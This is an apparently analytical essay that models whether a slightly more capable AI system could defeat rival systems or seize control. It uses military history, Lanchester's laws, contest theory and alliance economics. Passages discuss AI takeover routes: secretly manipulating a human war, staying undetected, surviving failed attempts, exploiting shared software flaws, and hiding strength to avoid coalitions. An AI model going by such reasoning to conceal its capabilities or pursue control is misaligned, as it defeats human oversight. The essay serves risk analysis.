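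The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* (2017) reports that the Germans had an advantage over the British and Americans whether they attacked or defended, and whether they won or lost. This consistency is Dupuy's best evidence that the advantage didn't come from luck or a badly chosen value for terrain, which would be unlikely to favor the same army every time.

Casualty figures also show a German advantage without relying on Dupuy's model. The Dupuy Institute's *Measuring Human Factors based upon Casualty Effectiveness* (2019) looks at attacks in the Kursk campaign in which the two sides had roughly equal numbers. On average, the Soviets lost 4.83 men for every German when attacking and 2.44 when defending. If the effects of quality and of defending multiply, German quality improved the casualty ratio by a factor of √(4.83 × 2.44), or about 3.4, and defending improved it by a factor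 of √(4.83/2.44), or about 1.4.

The cause is harder to establish. Dupuy credits training and leadership, because the equipment was similar. He quotes the Israeli chief of staff Rafael Eytan, who said after defeating Syrian forces in Lebanon in 1982 that the result would have been the same if the two armies had exchanged weapons. But an army can do better because its opponents have rigid plans or poor communications. A multiplier compares two armies, so the Germans' multiplier of 2.4 against the Soviets doesn't predict how they would have done against another army.

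### Five unequal battles

Lanchester's laws can give two estimates of quality for a single battle. One is the multiplier that the smaller side needs just to break even, which depends only on the starting numbers. The other uses the losses. If the smaller side goes from L₀ fighters to L₁ and the larger side from R₀ to R₁, the multiplier is

(R₀ − R₁) / (L₀ − L₁) under the linear law

and

(R₀² − R₁²) / (L₀² − L₁²) under the square law.

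The table applies both methods to five battles. The numbers are approximate. For the first three battles the losses include only deaths, and for the last two they are tanks or other armored vehicles.

| Battle | Smaller side | Larger side | Multiplier to break even (linear / square) | Multiplier from losses (linear / square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 Spaniards (won) | 5,000 Inca attendants | 30 / 890 | No upper limit |
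| Isandlwana, 1879 | 1,800 British and allied troops (lost) | 20,000 Zulus | 11 / 123 | 0.8 / 13 |
| Omdurman, 1898 | 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops (won) | 52,000 Mahdists | 2 / 4 | 230 / 410 |
| Northern Golan Heights, 1973 | 100 Israeli tanks (won) | 500 Syrian tanks | 5 / 25 | 3.7 / 21 |
| 73 Easting, 1991 | 21 American armored vehicles (won) | At least 44 Iraqi armored vehicles | 2.1 / 4.4 | No upper limit |

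At Cajamarca, in what is now Peru, Francisco Pizarro invited the Inca emperor Atahualpa to a meeting and hid his men in the buildings around the square. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* says Atahualpa felt he had little to fear, because an army of some 40,000 was stationed nearby. Most of the attendants he brought into the town had few weapons or none. The Spaniards attacked with horses, steel swords and a few guns, killed perhaps 2,000 people and captured Atahualpa without losing a man.

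If we include the army outside, the break-even multiplier under the square law is about 72,000, which is too large to be a plausible measure of fighting quality. Pizarro won because he had surprise on his side, Atahualpa made a mistake, and one person commanded the whole empire. Five independent AI systems have no single commander whose capture would disable them all, unless their software has the same flaw.

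Isandlwana and Omdurman show that a large advantage in weapons doesn't decide a battle by itself. In both battles, troops with modern rifles and artillery fought much larger armies that relied mainly on spears or swords. At Isandlwana, in southern Africa, the British commander had taken more than half his force elsewhere, and those left behind hadn't fortified their camp. They spread out in a thin line, and the Zulus surrounded and overwhelmed them. About 1,300 of the 1,800 defenders died, along with at least 1,000 Zulus.

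That night, at nearby Rorke's Drift, about 150 men held off 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus from the same army, losing 17 men. The defenders had the same rifles as the troops at Isandlwana and faced odds roughly twice as bad, but they fought behind barricades of grain sacks and biscuit boxes.

At Omdurman, in Sudan, the British and their allies waited in a prepared position with machine guns, artillery and gunboats on the Nile. The Mahdists, the army of an Islamic state, charged across open ground in daylight. About 11,000 of them died, compared with 48 on the other side. Better weapons explain part of the change since 1879, but they did so much damage only because the Mahdists attacked in the way that best suited those weapons. A night attack would have made the long-range guns much less useful.

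The fight on the northern Golan Heights is the closest to the running example, because Syria had five times as many tanks as the Israelis, and of similar quality. Syria also attacked by surprise and had better night-vision equipment. The Israelis had better-trained gunners and fired from prepared positions on high ground while the Syrians struggled across a ditch and minefields. After four days, Syria had lost about 260 tanks and the Israeli brigade about 70.

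By both laws, the brigade's multiplier was too low to win a fight to the finish. This fits what happened, since the brigade had only a handful of working tanks left in its main position when the Syrians withdrew, just as a few Israeli reinforcements arrived. Early in the war, on more open ground farther south, Syrian tanks broke through and nearly destroyed another Israeli brigade before reserves could stop them.

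At the Battle of 73 Easting, in the Iraqi desert, an American cavalry unit came upon a prepared Iraqi position during a sandstorm. In 23 minutes it destroyed 28 tanks, 16 armored personnel carriers and some 30 trucks, and lost nobody. Heat-sensing sights let the Americans see and hit Iraqi tanks whose crews couldn't see them. The American crews were also highly trained, and the Iraqis had made serious mistakes. They hadn't posted adequate lookouts, and they had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in properly, which marked their positions without giving much protection.

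Each victory had several causes, and we can't simply multiply their effects together, because one advantage often creates or strengthens another. Good sights, for example, help more against an enemy with no lookouts. These battles show that a small force can sometimes win when victory looks impossible, but a quality advantage of around 10% did not make up for a large shortage of fighters in any of them.

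### Cortés and Pizarro as a precedent for takeover

Kokotajlo uses the Spanish conquests to argue that a small but more capable force can take over a much larger society. He is answering the view that an AI could take over only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined. JoshuaFox wrote in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that this happened "at least twice", so it wasn't a fluke.

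Hernando Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. He fought the people of Tlaxcala, enemies of the Mexica (Aztec) empire, and then allied with them. The emperor Montezuma let the Spaniards into his capital, Tenochtitlán, where they took him hostage. When a second Spanish force came to arrest Cortés, he defeated it and recruited its soldiers. The Mexica drove the Spaniards out in 1520 and killed hundreds of them, but Cortés returned with tens of thousands of local allies and took the city in August 1521.

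Pizarro's conquest began with the ambush at Cajamarca. The Spaniards collected an enormous ransom for Atahualpa and executed him anyway. They then marched on Cuzco, the Inca capital, made allies among peoples whom the empire's internal conflicts had set against one another, and took the city in 1533.

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' advantages in technology and cunning were fairly small. They knew little about the places they invaded, and they fought among themselves. Yet he argues that each group took control of a region about 10,000 times its size. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured major ports around the Indian Ocean within a few years, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

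Critics reply that large numbers of local rebels joined the few hundred Spaniards. Kokotajlo grants this but says an AI would have such help too. An AI takeover might look like a world war between groups of people, in which the AI advises one group or secretly manipulates events, and ends up in charge when the fighting stops.

Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs is good evidence that a few conquerors can end up ruling millions. It doesn't support the claim that quality beats numbers, because Cortés won partly by gaining enough allies that his side was no longer the smaller one. Those allies were most of the fighters at the fall of Tenochtitlán.

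Disease is the harder objection. Smallpox and other illnesses from Europe eventually killed perhaps 90% or more of the people in the Americas, who had no immunity. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says that smallpox greatly weakened Montezuma's army and helped Cortés take the capital as much as military resources and strategy did. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father and started the civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, which Kokotajlo's critics attribute largely to Africans' immunity to these diseases.

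Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories. He also argues that even if disease cut the empires' strength by 90%, the Spaniards still beat opponents 1,000 times their size instead of 10,000. He adds that wars and other crises are common enough for an invader to find a vulnerable target. One critic answered that a country that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command and its farms collapse as well. Kokotajlo points out that the Inca empire survived its first epidemic and could still field large armies.

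Albuquerque's victories show that an outnumbered force could win without the help of disease, but he was mostly capturing ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire. The conquests in the Americas don't establish that a small advantage is enough, because we can't tell how Cortés and Pizarro would have done against healthy and united opponents.

The bigger problem for the running example is that the Spanish had much more than the equivalent of an 18-point rating lead. The Incas had never seen horses or steel swords and apparently didn't know that Cortés had taken an emperor hostage a decade earlier, so Pizarro could use the same trick. Where people had time to learn, the advantage shrank. The Mapuche of southern Chile adopted horses and new tactics, killed two Spanish governors and stayed independent for centuries. A leading AI system could surprise its rivals with an unfamiliar attack,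 but rivals only slightly behind would probably understand and copy it much faster than the Mapuche adapted to the Spanish.

### Why outnumbered winners are easy to remember

Battles like Omdurman and Cajamarca are famous largely because their results were unusual. The Dupuy Institute's *More Combat Results Tables from War by Numbers* (2020) argues that military history tends to be a study of exceptions, and that people remember the exceptions and forget the norms. A list of outnumbered armies that won is little evidence of how often outnumbered armies win, because it leaves out those that lost.

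Selection also affects which battles take place. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019), attackers won 54% of the battles in which they were the smaller side. The institute explains this partly by which battles it chose to study and partly by which battles the attackers chose to fight. An outnumbered army with no other advantage usually tries to avoid battle. Those that attack anyway tend to have better training, morale or position, so their results overstate the chances of an average army of the same size.

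The next table shows how often attackers won at different *force ratios* (the attackers' numbers divided by the defenders'). The middle column comes from Yigit's *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (2000). The last column, which covers modern engagements, comes from another 2019 post by the Dupuy Institute. The three sets overlap.

| Force ratio | 243 battles, 1600–1900 | 543 battles, 1620–1973 | About 650 engagements, 1904–1991 |
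|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 54% | 51% | 39% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 56% | 49% | 55% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 63% | 61% | 59% |
| 2 to 3 | 52% | 63% | 77% |
| 3 or more | 71% | 68% | 74% |

(Yigit counts exact parity in the first row.)

Numbers help, but much less reliably than either of Lanchester's laws suggests. In the modern engagements, defenders who faced at least three times their number held out in 47 of 183 cases. Attackers won all 22 engagements in which they had more than eight times as many troops. An American army manual gives the defender an even chance at three to one, which on this evidence overstates the defender's chances.

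In Tullock's contest formula, the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two sides' resources raised to the power m, the decisiveness exponent. The formula fits the modern engagements best when m is about 0.9, which is between the values for training compute in Connect Four and in Hex. A leader facing a coalition with 4.5 times its strength would then win about 21% of battles. This estimate is probably too high, because many of the outnumbered sides in the data had some other advantage that led them to fight, which makes numbers look less important than they are.

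The figures also mix armies of very different quality, which can hide or even reverse the effect of numbers. In the Arab-Israeli wars of 1956–73, attackers won 13 of 17 engagements when they were outnumbered, but only three of 11 when they had about three to six times as many troops, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Post-World War II Cases from the Division-level Database* (2019). This pattern arose because the Israelis launched nearly all the outnumbered attacks, while the Arab armies usually attacked with a large advantage in numbers.

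Both numbers and quality affected results on the Eastern Front. In the battles of Kharkov and Kursk in 1943, German attacks failed in one case out of five when the sides were about equal or the Germans were outnumbered, and in none of 21 when the Germans had at least 1.9 times as many troops. Soviet attacks failed 70% of the time when the Soviets had about as many troops as the Germans or fewer, and 44% of the time when they had about two to three times as many. Even with that advantage, Soviet attacks failed more often than German attacks without one.

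*On the Production of Victory* (2002), a statistical study of battles from 1600 to 1973, tries to separate these causes by estimating the effect of numbers alongside factors such as leadership, morale and surprise. It finds that numerical superiority remained crucial throughout the period, though the other factors mattered too. This is roughly what one would expect if better armies are more willing to fight while outnumbered, so that raw win rates understate the value of numbers.

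### Biddle and the use of force

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that neither numbers nor technology explains modern battles very well. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he sorts theories of victory into those based on numbers, those based on technology and those based on *force employment*, the way an army uses what it has. He thinks none of the existing theories is well supported by evidence. The usual measures of military capability, he says, predict winners no better than a coin toss. Before the 1991 Gulf War, even the closest prominent forecast of American losses was too high by more than a factor of two, and some official projections were too high by more than a factor of 200.

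Biddle's own explanation begins with machine guns and artillery, which by 1914 had made it suicidal to move large groups of soldiers across open ground. Armies responded with what he calls the *modern system*. Soldiers spread out, use cover and move in small groups, and some fire at the enemy to keep them from shooting back while others advance. Tanks, infantry and artillery work together. Defenders hold positions in depth and keep reserves behind them, so a breakthrough at one point doesn't decide the battle.

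Better enemy weapons make less difference to an army that does all this well, because it exposes little of itself, while an army that can't do it suffers more and more as weapons improve. On this account, the Iraqis lost so badly at 73 Easting because American weapons and Iraqi mistakes reinforced each other. In computer simulations of the battle, Biddle found that the Americans would have suffered far heavier losses if they had lacked heat-sensing sights or if the Iraqis had prepared their positions properly.

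Superior numbers can therefore be decisive or almost useless, depending on whether the larger side can keep its troops alive long enough to use them. A review of Biddle's book, *Military Power* (2005), puts the claim more cautiously, saying he gives force employment as big a role as numbers and technology. Force employment isn't entirely separate from numbers and technology either, because wealth buys training as well as weapons. The political scientist Michael Beckley finds that economic development seems to be the main source of military effectiveness, since richer countries field better forces than poorer countries with economies of similar size.

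Under Biddle's theory, if the leader in the running example has mastered some way of fighting that its rivals haven't, it might defeat them with few losses, and their numbers would offer little protection. We can't tell from a general lead of 18 rating points whether such a gap exists. If all six systems know how to hide, disperse their computers and keep reserves, Biddle would expect the leader's better weapons to make much less difference. A system with 90% of the leader's strength could probably avoid the Iraqis' mistakes, at least after seeing them once.

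## Does the leader have to win once, every time, or on balance?

A lead too small to decide one contest can still decide a long series of them, but it helps much less if the leader must win every one. In the running example, the leader's 18-point lead gives it a probability p of 52.6% of winning a contest against one rival, ignoring draws. If each result is independent of the others, the leader wins all of n contests with probability p^n and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

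| Number of contests | Leader wins most of them | Leader wins all of them | Leader wins at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 5 | 55% | 4% | 98% |
| 25 | 60% | 1 in 9 million | Almost certain |
| 101 | 70% | Essentially never | Almost certain |
| 1,000 | 95% | Essentially never | Almost certain |

In 1,000 contests, the leader wins 526 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.526 × 0.474), or about 16. The leader misses a majority only if it wins at least 26 fewer than this average, which happens about one time in 20. The leader's expected surplus of wins grows in proportion to the number of contests, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

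Beating all five rivals in single contests is much harder, because the chance of doing so is 0.526^5, or only 4%. For an even chance, the leader must have a 0.5^(1/5), or 87%, chance of beating each rival, which is odds of 6.7 to 1. By the Elo formula, that takes a lead of 400 × log10(6.7), or about 330 points, more than five times Stockfish's margin over Reckless.

The leader could get around this by settling each rivalry over many contests, with the winner being whichever system wins most of them. With 460 contests per rival, it would have an 87% chance of beating any one rival and an even chance of beating all five. With 1,000 contests per rival, its chance of beating all five would be 77%. A slightly stronger system therefore has reason to prefer many small contests, while a slightly weaker one has reason to stake everything on a few.

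Business is often a long series of contests. A company that loses one customer can compete for the next, so a small advantage in quality may gradually win it most of the market. An attempt to seize power doesn't work this way if one defeat could get the leader shut down.

### One success or no failures

A side that needs only one success benefits from making more attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, 69 attempts give an even chance that at least one does. A side that must succeed at every step is less likely to win the more steps there are. With a 99% chance of success at each step, it has only an even chance of getting through 69 of them.

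When successes are rare, a rival can easily make up for lower quality with more attempts. If its attempts are 90% as likely to work as the leader's, it needs only about 11% more of them to match the leader. When the leader must win every step in a chain, a small lead soon becomes inadequate as the number of steps grows. To have an even chance of winning ten steps in a row against opponents who are all equally strong, the leader needs a lead of about 460 points. For 20 steps it needs about 580, and each further doubling adds roughly 120.

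*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a conflict between an attacker who needs to win on only one front and a defender who has to hold all of them. Each side decides how much to spend on each front and loses that money whether or not it wins. A side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total spending there, which is Tullock's contest formula with m = 1.

*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010) gives the solution. Let A be the value of success to the attacker, D the value of success to the defender, and n the number of fronts.

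- If D is at least (n − 1)A, both sides spread their spending evenly. The defender holds each front with probability D/(A + D), and all of them with that probability raised to the power n.
- If D is smaller, the defender gives up without spending anything with probability 1 − D/((n − 1)A). Otherwise it holds each front with probability (n − 1)/n.

Suppose a defender must hold all five fronts to succeed, and both sides value success equally. The defender gives up 75% of the time, because one breach would waste everything it committed elsewhere. When it fights, it holds all five with probability (4/5)^5, or 33%, so it succeeds about 8% of the time.

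In this model, being 11% more effective has the same effect on the odds as valuing success 11% more. If the leader in the running example were the defender, its lead would therefore raise its chance of holding all five fronts from 8.2% to 9.1%. With only one front to hold, it would have its usual 52.6% chance. Having to hold four more fronts lowers the leader's chance far more than its lead raises it. Clark and Konrad find that if there are enough fronts, the defender has nothing to gain from the conflict, even with an advantage on every front.

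Kovenock and colleagues tried the game on 96 students, with four targets instead of five. In one version, success was worth five times as much to the defender as to the attacker. The attackers spent less than a quarter as much as the defenders and still won 51% of the time, close to the predicted 52%. In theory, they should have attacked all four targets, because the first few tokens on a target help the most, but almost half the time they attacked only one. That is the right strategy if the higher spender always wins, and when the experimenters used that rule, attackers hit at most one target more than 80% of the time.

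### Dividing forces in Colonel Blotto

Clark and Konrad's players can spend as much as they think worthwhile, but in a *Colonel Blotto game* each side has a fixed force to divide among several fields, and whoever sends more to a field wins it. A predictable plan loses to an opponent who sends slightly more to most of the fields and abandons the rest, so good players have to divide their forces at random. The mathematician Émile Borel first described the game in 1921, but according to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), no one worked out how sides of unequal strength should play with three or more equally valuable fields until 2006.

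A simpler version, the *General Lotto game*, requires each side to stay within its budget only on average. If the smaller side has a budget of X and the larger has Y, the smaller side wins an average share of X/(2Y) of the fields. If it has to win all n fields, its chance is X/(2nY), as if its opponent's budget were n times as large. If it has to win only one, its chance is 1 − Y/(2nX), provided Y is less than nX.

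Suppose the leader has a force of 1, the coalition has a force of 4.5, and they compete over five fields. The table compares the General Lotto results with the results under a strict limit on each side's force.

| What the leader is trying to win | Result if budgets hold on average | Result if budgets are strict |
|---|---|---|
| As many fields as possible | 11% of the fields | 4% of the fields |
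| At least one field | 55% chance | 20% chance |
| All five fields | 2% chance | No chance |

Under strict budgets, the coalition can match the leader's whole force on four fields but not on the fifth. The leader's best plan is to attack one field at random, which works one time in five. If the leader needs to win all five, the coalition can stop it by putting its whole force on one. A strict budget seems right for a single clash, while the looser version may be closer to a long conflict in which both sides can save resources and choose when to use them.

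In either version, the leader does far better if winning one field is enough, but under strict budgets a coalition with five times the leader's force could block it completely by matching that force on every field. But Paarporn and Marden show that defenses fixed in advance, where the opponent can see them, are less effective than the same resources held back.

They also consider two allies who defend separate fields against a common opponent. One ally can sometimes gain by giving some of its resources to the other, because this draws the opponent's forces away. It can also sometimes gain by surrendering something of value to the opponent, because it then has less worth attacking. The opponent may then attack its ally with more force.

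### One opening or an unbroken chain?

People who think an AI system seeking control needs to succeed only once point to the many chances it will have. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio argues that if a recipe for a rogue AI became generally accessible, one or a few genocidal people would be enough to build one. The campaign group PauseAI assumes that a successful takeover would be permanent. If so, defenders would have to stop every attempt, and an attacker that survived its failures could keep trying.

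The opposing argument is that a takeover needs many things to go right together. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, describes his team's attempt to work out how AI could cause human extinction. They concluded that the AI would have to

- adopt extinction as an objective
- gain control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical factories
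- persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough
- keep going without human support after society started to collapse.

If any of these were missing, the plan would fail. If each had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the AI would succeed about 6% of the time. However, extinction is much harder to achieve than control, since a country can surrender with nearly all its people alive.

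The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI systems would need a range of advanced capabilities to cause a loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores AI systems on misaligned motives, operational capabilities and weakened human control. It multiplies the three scores because the danger is high only when all three occur together.

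A leader that relies on secrecy may have to avoid detection many times in a row. If it has a 99% chance of remaining undetected each day, it has less than a 3% chance of staying hidden for a year. To have an even chance, it would need a daily risk of detection below 1 in 500.

But a real plan may offer several ways to complete each step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models an attack as a series of stages, where a stage can have alternative routes and any one of them is enough. Suppose a plan has five steps and each route has a 50% chance of working. With one route per step, the plan succeeds 3% of the time. With three independent routes per step, each step succeeds 87.5% of the time and the plan succeeds 51% of the time. A long list of required steps is therefore weak evidence of safety unless each step is hard to complete by every available route.

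Bengio's own estimate of the risk combines both kinds of reasoning. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks readers for four probabilities. P₁ is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. P₂ is the chance that someone will then deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal, P₃ that someone will make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and P₄ that existing defenses will protect us anyway. The risk is roughly

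P₁ × (1 − (1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)) × (1 − P₄).

For the harm to occur, the technology must exist, the defenses must fail, and at least one of the two kinds of misuse must happen. If all four probabilities are 50%, the risk is 19%. Bengio agrees that many safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help counter a rogue one. He worries most about an algorithmic improvement that puts one system far above the rest.

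### What happens after a failed attempt

Whether one opening is enough depends largely on whether the leader can try again. Suppose that each attempt works with probability p, and each failure gets the leader shut down with probability q. If it survives, it tries again with the same chances. Its probability of eventually succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose each of the leader's attempts has a 5% chance of success. If failures have no consequences, the leader can keep trying until it succeeds. If one failure in 20 is fatal, its overall chance of success is 51%. That chance falls to 10% if half of failures are fatal, and to 5% if all of them are.

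If one failure in 20 is fatal, the leader would eventually succeed 51% of the time, and a rival with 90% of the leader's chance per attempt would succeed 49% of the time. A slight lead matters much less here than how well others can notice a failed attempt, trace it and act on it. Failures may also change the odds, because defenders can fix the hole an attacker used and the attacker can learn which defenses to avoid.

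A takeover may not be permanent. If some rivals survive, the leader has to defeat every later attempt to remove it. PauseAI's assumption that a takeover is permanent fits a leader that has disabled everyone able to resist, but disabling them all may take a long series of successes.

### When results are linked

These calculations are less reliable if the outcomes of the contests depend on a shared factor. Suppose nobody knows whether the leader's abilities suit a particular kind of conflict. If they do, the leader wins 90% of contests, and if they don't, it wins 15%. If both cases are equally likely, its average chance of winning a single contest is 52.5%, almost the same as before.

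| What the leader has to do | Independent results | Unknown suitability | All results the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win most of 1,000 contests | 95% | 50% | 53% |
| Win all five contests | 4% | 30% | 53% |
| Win at least one of five contests | 98% | 78% | 53% |

Correlation between contests helps a side that must win every contest, and hurts a side that needs only one win or relies on many contests to even out its luck. It also explains why the leader won 18% of the time in the earlier free-for-all with a decisiveness exponent of 1, but beats all five rivals in separate contests only 4% of the time. In the toy model of the free-for-all, the leader's single best idea competes with everyone else's, so an idea good enough to beat one rival will often beat the others too.

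Multiplying the chances of each step as if they were independent can make a chain look much more fragile than it is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* avoids this by defining each stage's probability on the assumption that all earlier stages have succeeded. In the example of unknown suitability, the leader has a 52.5% chance of winning the first contest. If it wins, its chance in the second rises to 79%, because the first win is evidence that its abilities suit the conflict. Clark and Konrad's model also treats luck on each front as independent. Their result weakens if the defender's fronts tend to hold or fall together, because having many fronts then hurts the defender less.

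The coalition can influence how likely its members are to fail together, but the best choice depends on what the leader needs. Suppose each of five rivals uses software with a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the leader can exploit. If they all use the same software, the leader has a 10% chance of getting into all five and otherwise gets into none. If they use different software with independent flaws, the leader's chance of getting into all five falls to 1 in 100,000, but its chance of getting into at least one rises to 41%. Different software is therefore worse for the coalition if the leader only needs to steal a dangerous file that all five store.

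## Would rival AI systems act together against the leader?

The five rivals in the running example can bring 4.5 times the leader's strength against it, but only if they all fight. Each has its own owner, and each would be better off if the other four did the fighting. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem in alliances between countries, and many of their models predict that allies will contribute much less than they could.

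### Why allies hold back

Defense against a common enemy is a *public good*. If an alliance stops the enemy, every member is safe, including those that paid nothing. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) worked out how this affects military budgets. Suppose a large country would buy 100 units of defense on its own, and a small one would buy 40. Once they are allies, the small country has more protection than it would have paid for, so it stops buying. The alliance ends up with 100 units instead of 140.

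In practice small members usually pay something, but large ones still tend to pay more than their share. In 1964, the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defense, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. (Portugal, which was fighting colonial wars in Africa, spent 7.7%.)

Among five equal rivals, no member is large enough to provide most of the defense. In the simplest version of the model, the five together would produce only as much defense as one would alone. Under the pooling formula, the last rivals have little reason to join. The first rival to resist cuts the leader's chance of winning from 100% to 53%, and the second cuts it to 36%. The fifth would risk everything it has to cut that chance from 22% to 18%.

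Olson and Zeckhauser make an exception for all-out war, when a country may put everything it can spare into defense regardless of how much its allies spend. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as the United States contributed more and more. Rivals that expected the leader to disable them within weeks might behave like Britain, but if the threat were slow and ambiguous, they would still be tempted to wait for others to act.

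### The fight over the prize

Allies may also have to fight each other after they win. *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) models both problems using Tullock's contest formula with a decisiveness exponent of 1. Two allies face one opponent as capable as each of them, and each player decides how much effort to spend. If the allies have agreed to split the prize, they win only a third of the time, because each gets half the prize and leaves some of the work to the other. If they have to fight over the prize afterwards, they win a fifth of the time.

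The same reasoning works for five rivals. Let victory be worth 1 to the leader and v to each rival. Each player adds effort until another unit would cost more than it gains, which makes the rivals' total effort v times the leader's. Since their effort is 90% as effective, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + 0.9v).

The number of rivals isn't in the formula, because each additional member leads the others to do less.

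| What the rivals expect from victory | v | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Every rival benefits in full, and they choose their effort jointly | 5 | 18% |
| Every rival benefits in full, but each chooses its own effort | 1 | 53% |
| Each gets a fifth of the prize | 0.2 | 85% |
| They fight one another for the prize | 0.04 | 97% |

In the top row, each rival counts the benefit to all five, which gives the same 18% as perfect pooling. The difference between 18% and 97% comes entirely from incentives, since the players' abilities are the same in every row.

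If the rivals mainly want to survive, one of the top two rows applies, because one rival's survival takes nothing away from another's. The bottom two rows fit a struggle over who will control the world next. The model also assumes that everyone can use as many resources as they like, but real rivals have a limited number of chips and may as well use them in an emergency.

*Olson vs. Coase* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2002) found that alliances can be so inefficient that nobody would want to form one. In its model, three players compete for a prize worth 1, and a player's costs rise with the square of its effort. If three equal players fight separately, each wins a third of the time and gets 0.22 on average after costs. If two of them ally and then fight each other for the prize if they win, the pair wins only 46% of the time. Each ally's payoff falls to 0.15, and the lone opponent's rises to 0.41.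 Esteban and Sákovics tried every possible division of strength among the three players and found none in which two players both gained by allying, while the player facing the alliance always gained.

This result depends on the assumption that allies cannot make binding agreements. In earlier work, Esteban and Sákovics let allies divide the prize without fighting, and alliances could then form, at least when the third player was much weaker than the other two combined. This condition offers some reassurance to a leader with strong rivals, but people facing several powerful AI systems could be the much weaker player that the others ally against.

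People are better allies than the models predict. Ke and colleagues had students in Munich play the game for a prize of 450 points. In theory, two allies should together have spent 50 points if they would share the prize and 18 if they would fight over it. They spent much more in both cases, and seemingly just as much when they knew they would fight each other afterwards as when they would share the prize. But fighting on the same side did little to reduce their hostility once the common enemy was gone.

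In a later experiment by Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015), allies who would get unequal shares of the prize were more likely to fight over it, and expecting that fight made them less successful against the enemy. Unenforceable promises not to attack each other didn't make peace between them more likely.

### When alliances do form

Countries do form alliances, so economists have looked for what is missing from the models that are pessimistic about them. Konrad's *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances* reviews several possibilities, including limited budgets, efforts that reinforce each other and favoritism toward one's own group.

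If the players' strengths are fixed, they have no effort to hold back. *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* (Skaperdas, 1998) shows that two players will then unite against a third if and only if strength has increasing returns, so that they are stronger combined than the sum of their separate strengths. In Tullock's formula, this means a decisiveness exponent m above 1, so the steep returns that would make a small lead decisive would also give the rivals a reason to ally. In the running example, suppose the rivals either fight everyone at once or first fight the leader together and, if they win, fight each other. With m = 1, each rival has a 16% chance of ending up on top either way. Allying raises that chance from 16% to 17% with m = 1.25, the exponent for training compute in Hex, and from 16% to 20% with m = 3.

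Limited budgets can also give weaker players a reason to ally. Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, study a contest in which the highest spender always wins. According to Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, two weaker players gain from pooling their budgets if each has more than half as much as the strongest player and all three budgets together are worth less than the prize. Rivals with 90% of the leader's resources meet the first condition, and the second is plausible when the prize is control of the future. However, the model has only three players.

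An alliance also works better when each member supplies something the others lack. *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021) finds that alliances form when members' efforts are moderately complementary, but not when complementarity is too strong or one member's effort can easily replace another's. If one AI company is good at finding software flaws and another runs the data centers that need fixing, they have more reason to cooperate than companies that all offer the same thing.

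Even when rivals would benefit from an alliance against the leader, they may not all join it. Suppose m = 2 and the leader has only three rivals. If all three unite, they beat the leader 88% of the time. But two of them could then turn on the third, which would have a 20% chance of beating them. A rival that expects the other two to turn on it would prevail only 18% of the time if it joined. It would prevail 24% of the time if it instead allied with one other rival against the leader and the remaining rival.

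Bloch describes a general result of this kind by Guofu Tan and Ruqu Wang. With four players, the three weaker ones unite against the strongest if it is stronger than the two weakest combined. Otherwise the players form two pairs. So the others unite against a leader that is far ahead, while a leader that is 10% ahead will probably have an ally.

Treaties can make rivals more likely to help each other by penalizing those that stand aside. Suppose the leader attacks one rival, and another must decide whether to help. Its help would lower the leader's chance of winning from 53% to 36%. In a model Bloch presents, the harm the helper would suffer from fighting is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full harm of defeat, so it would help only 17% of the time. If it had promised to help, and breaking its promise would harm it half as much as defeat, it would help 67% of the time. That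 might deter the leader from attacking.

### What the leader can do about it

A leader that expects others to unite against it has good reason to look weaker than it is. Konrad and Morath (2018) show that the choice to join an alliance can reveal a player's strength, because strong players prefer to stand alone. Strong players may therefore want to appear weak. An 18-point lead is easy to hide, since it would take about 1,400 games to reveal even if every system played its best. The rivals may not know which of the six systems to unite against.

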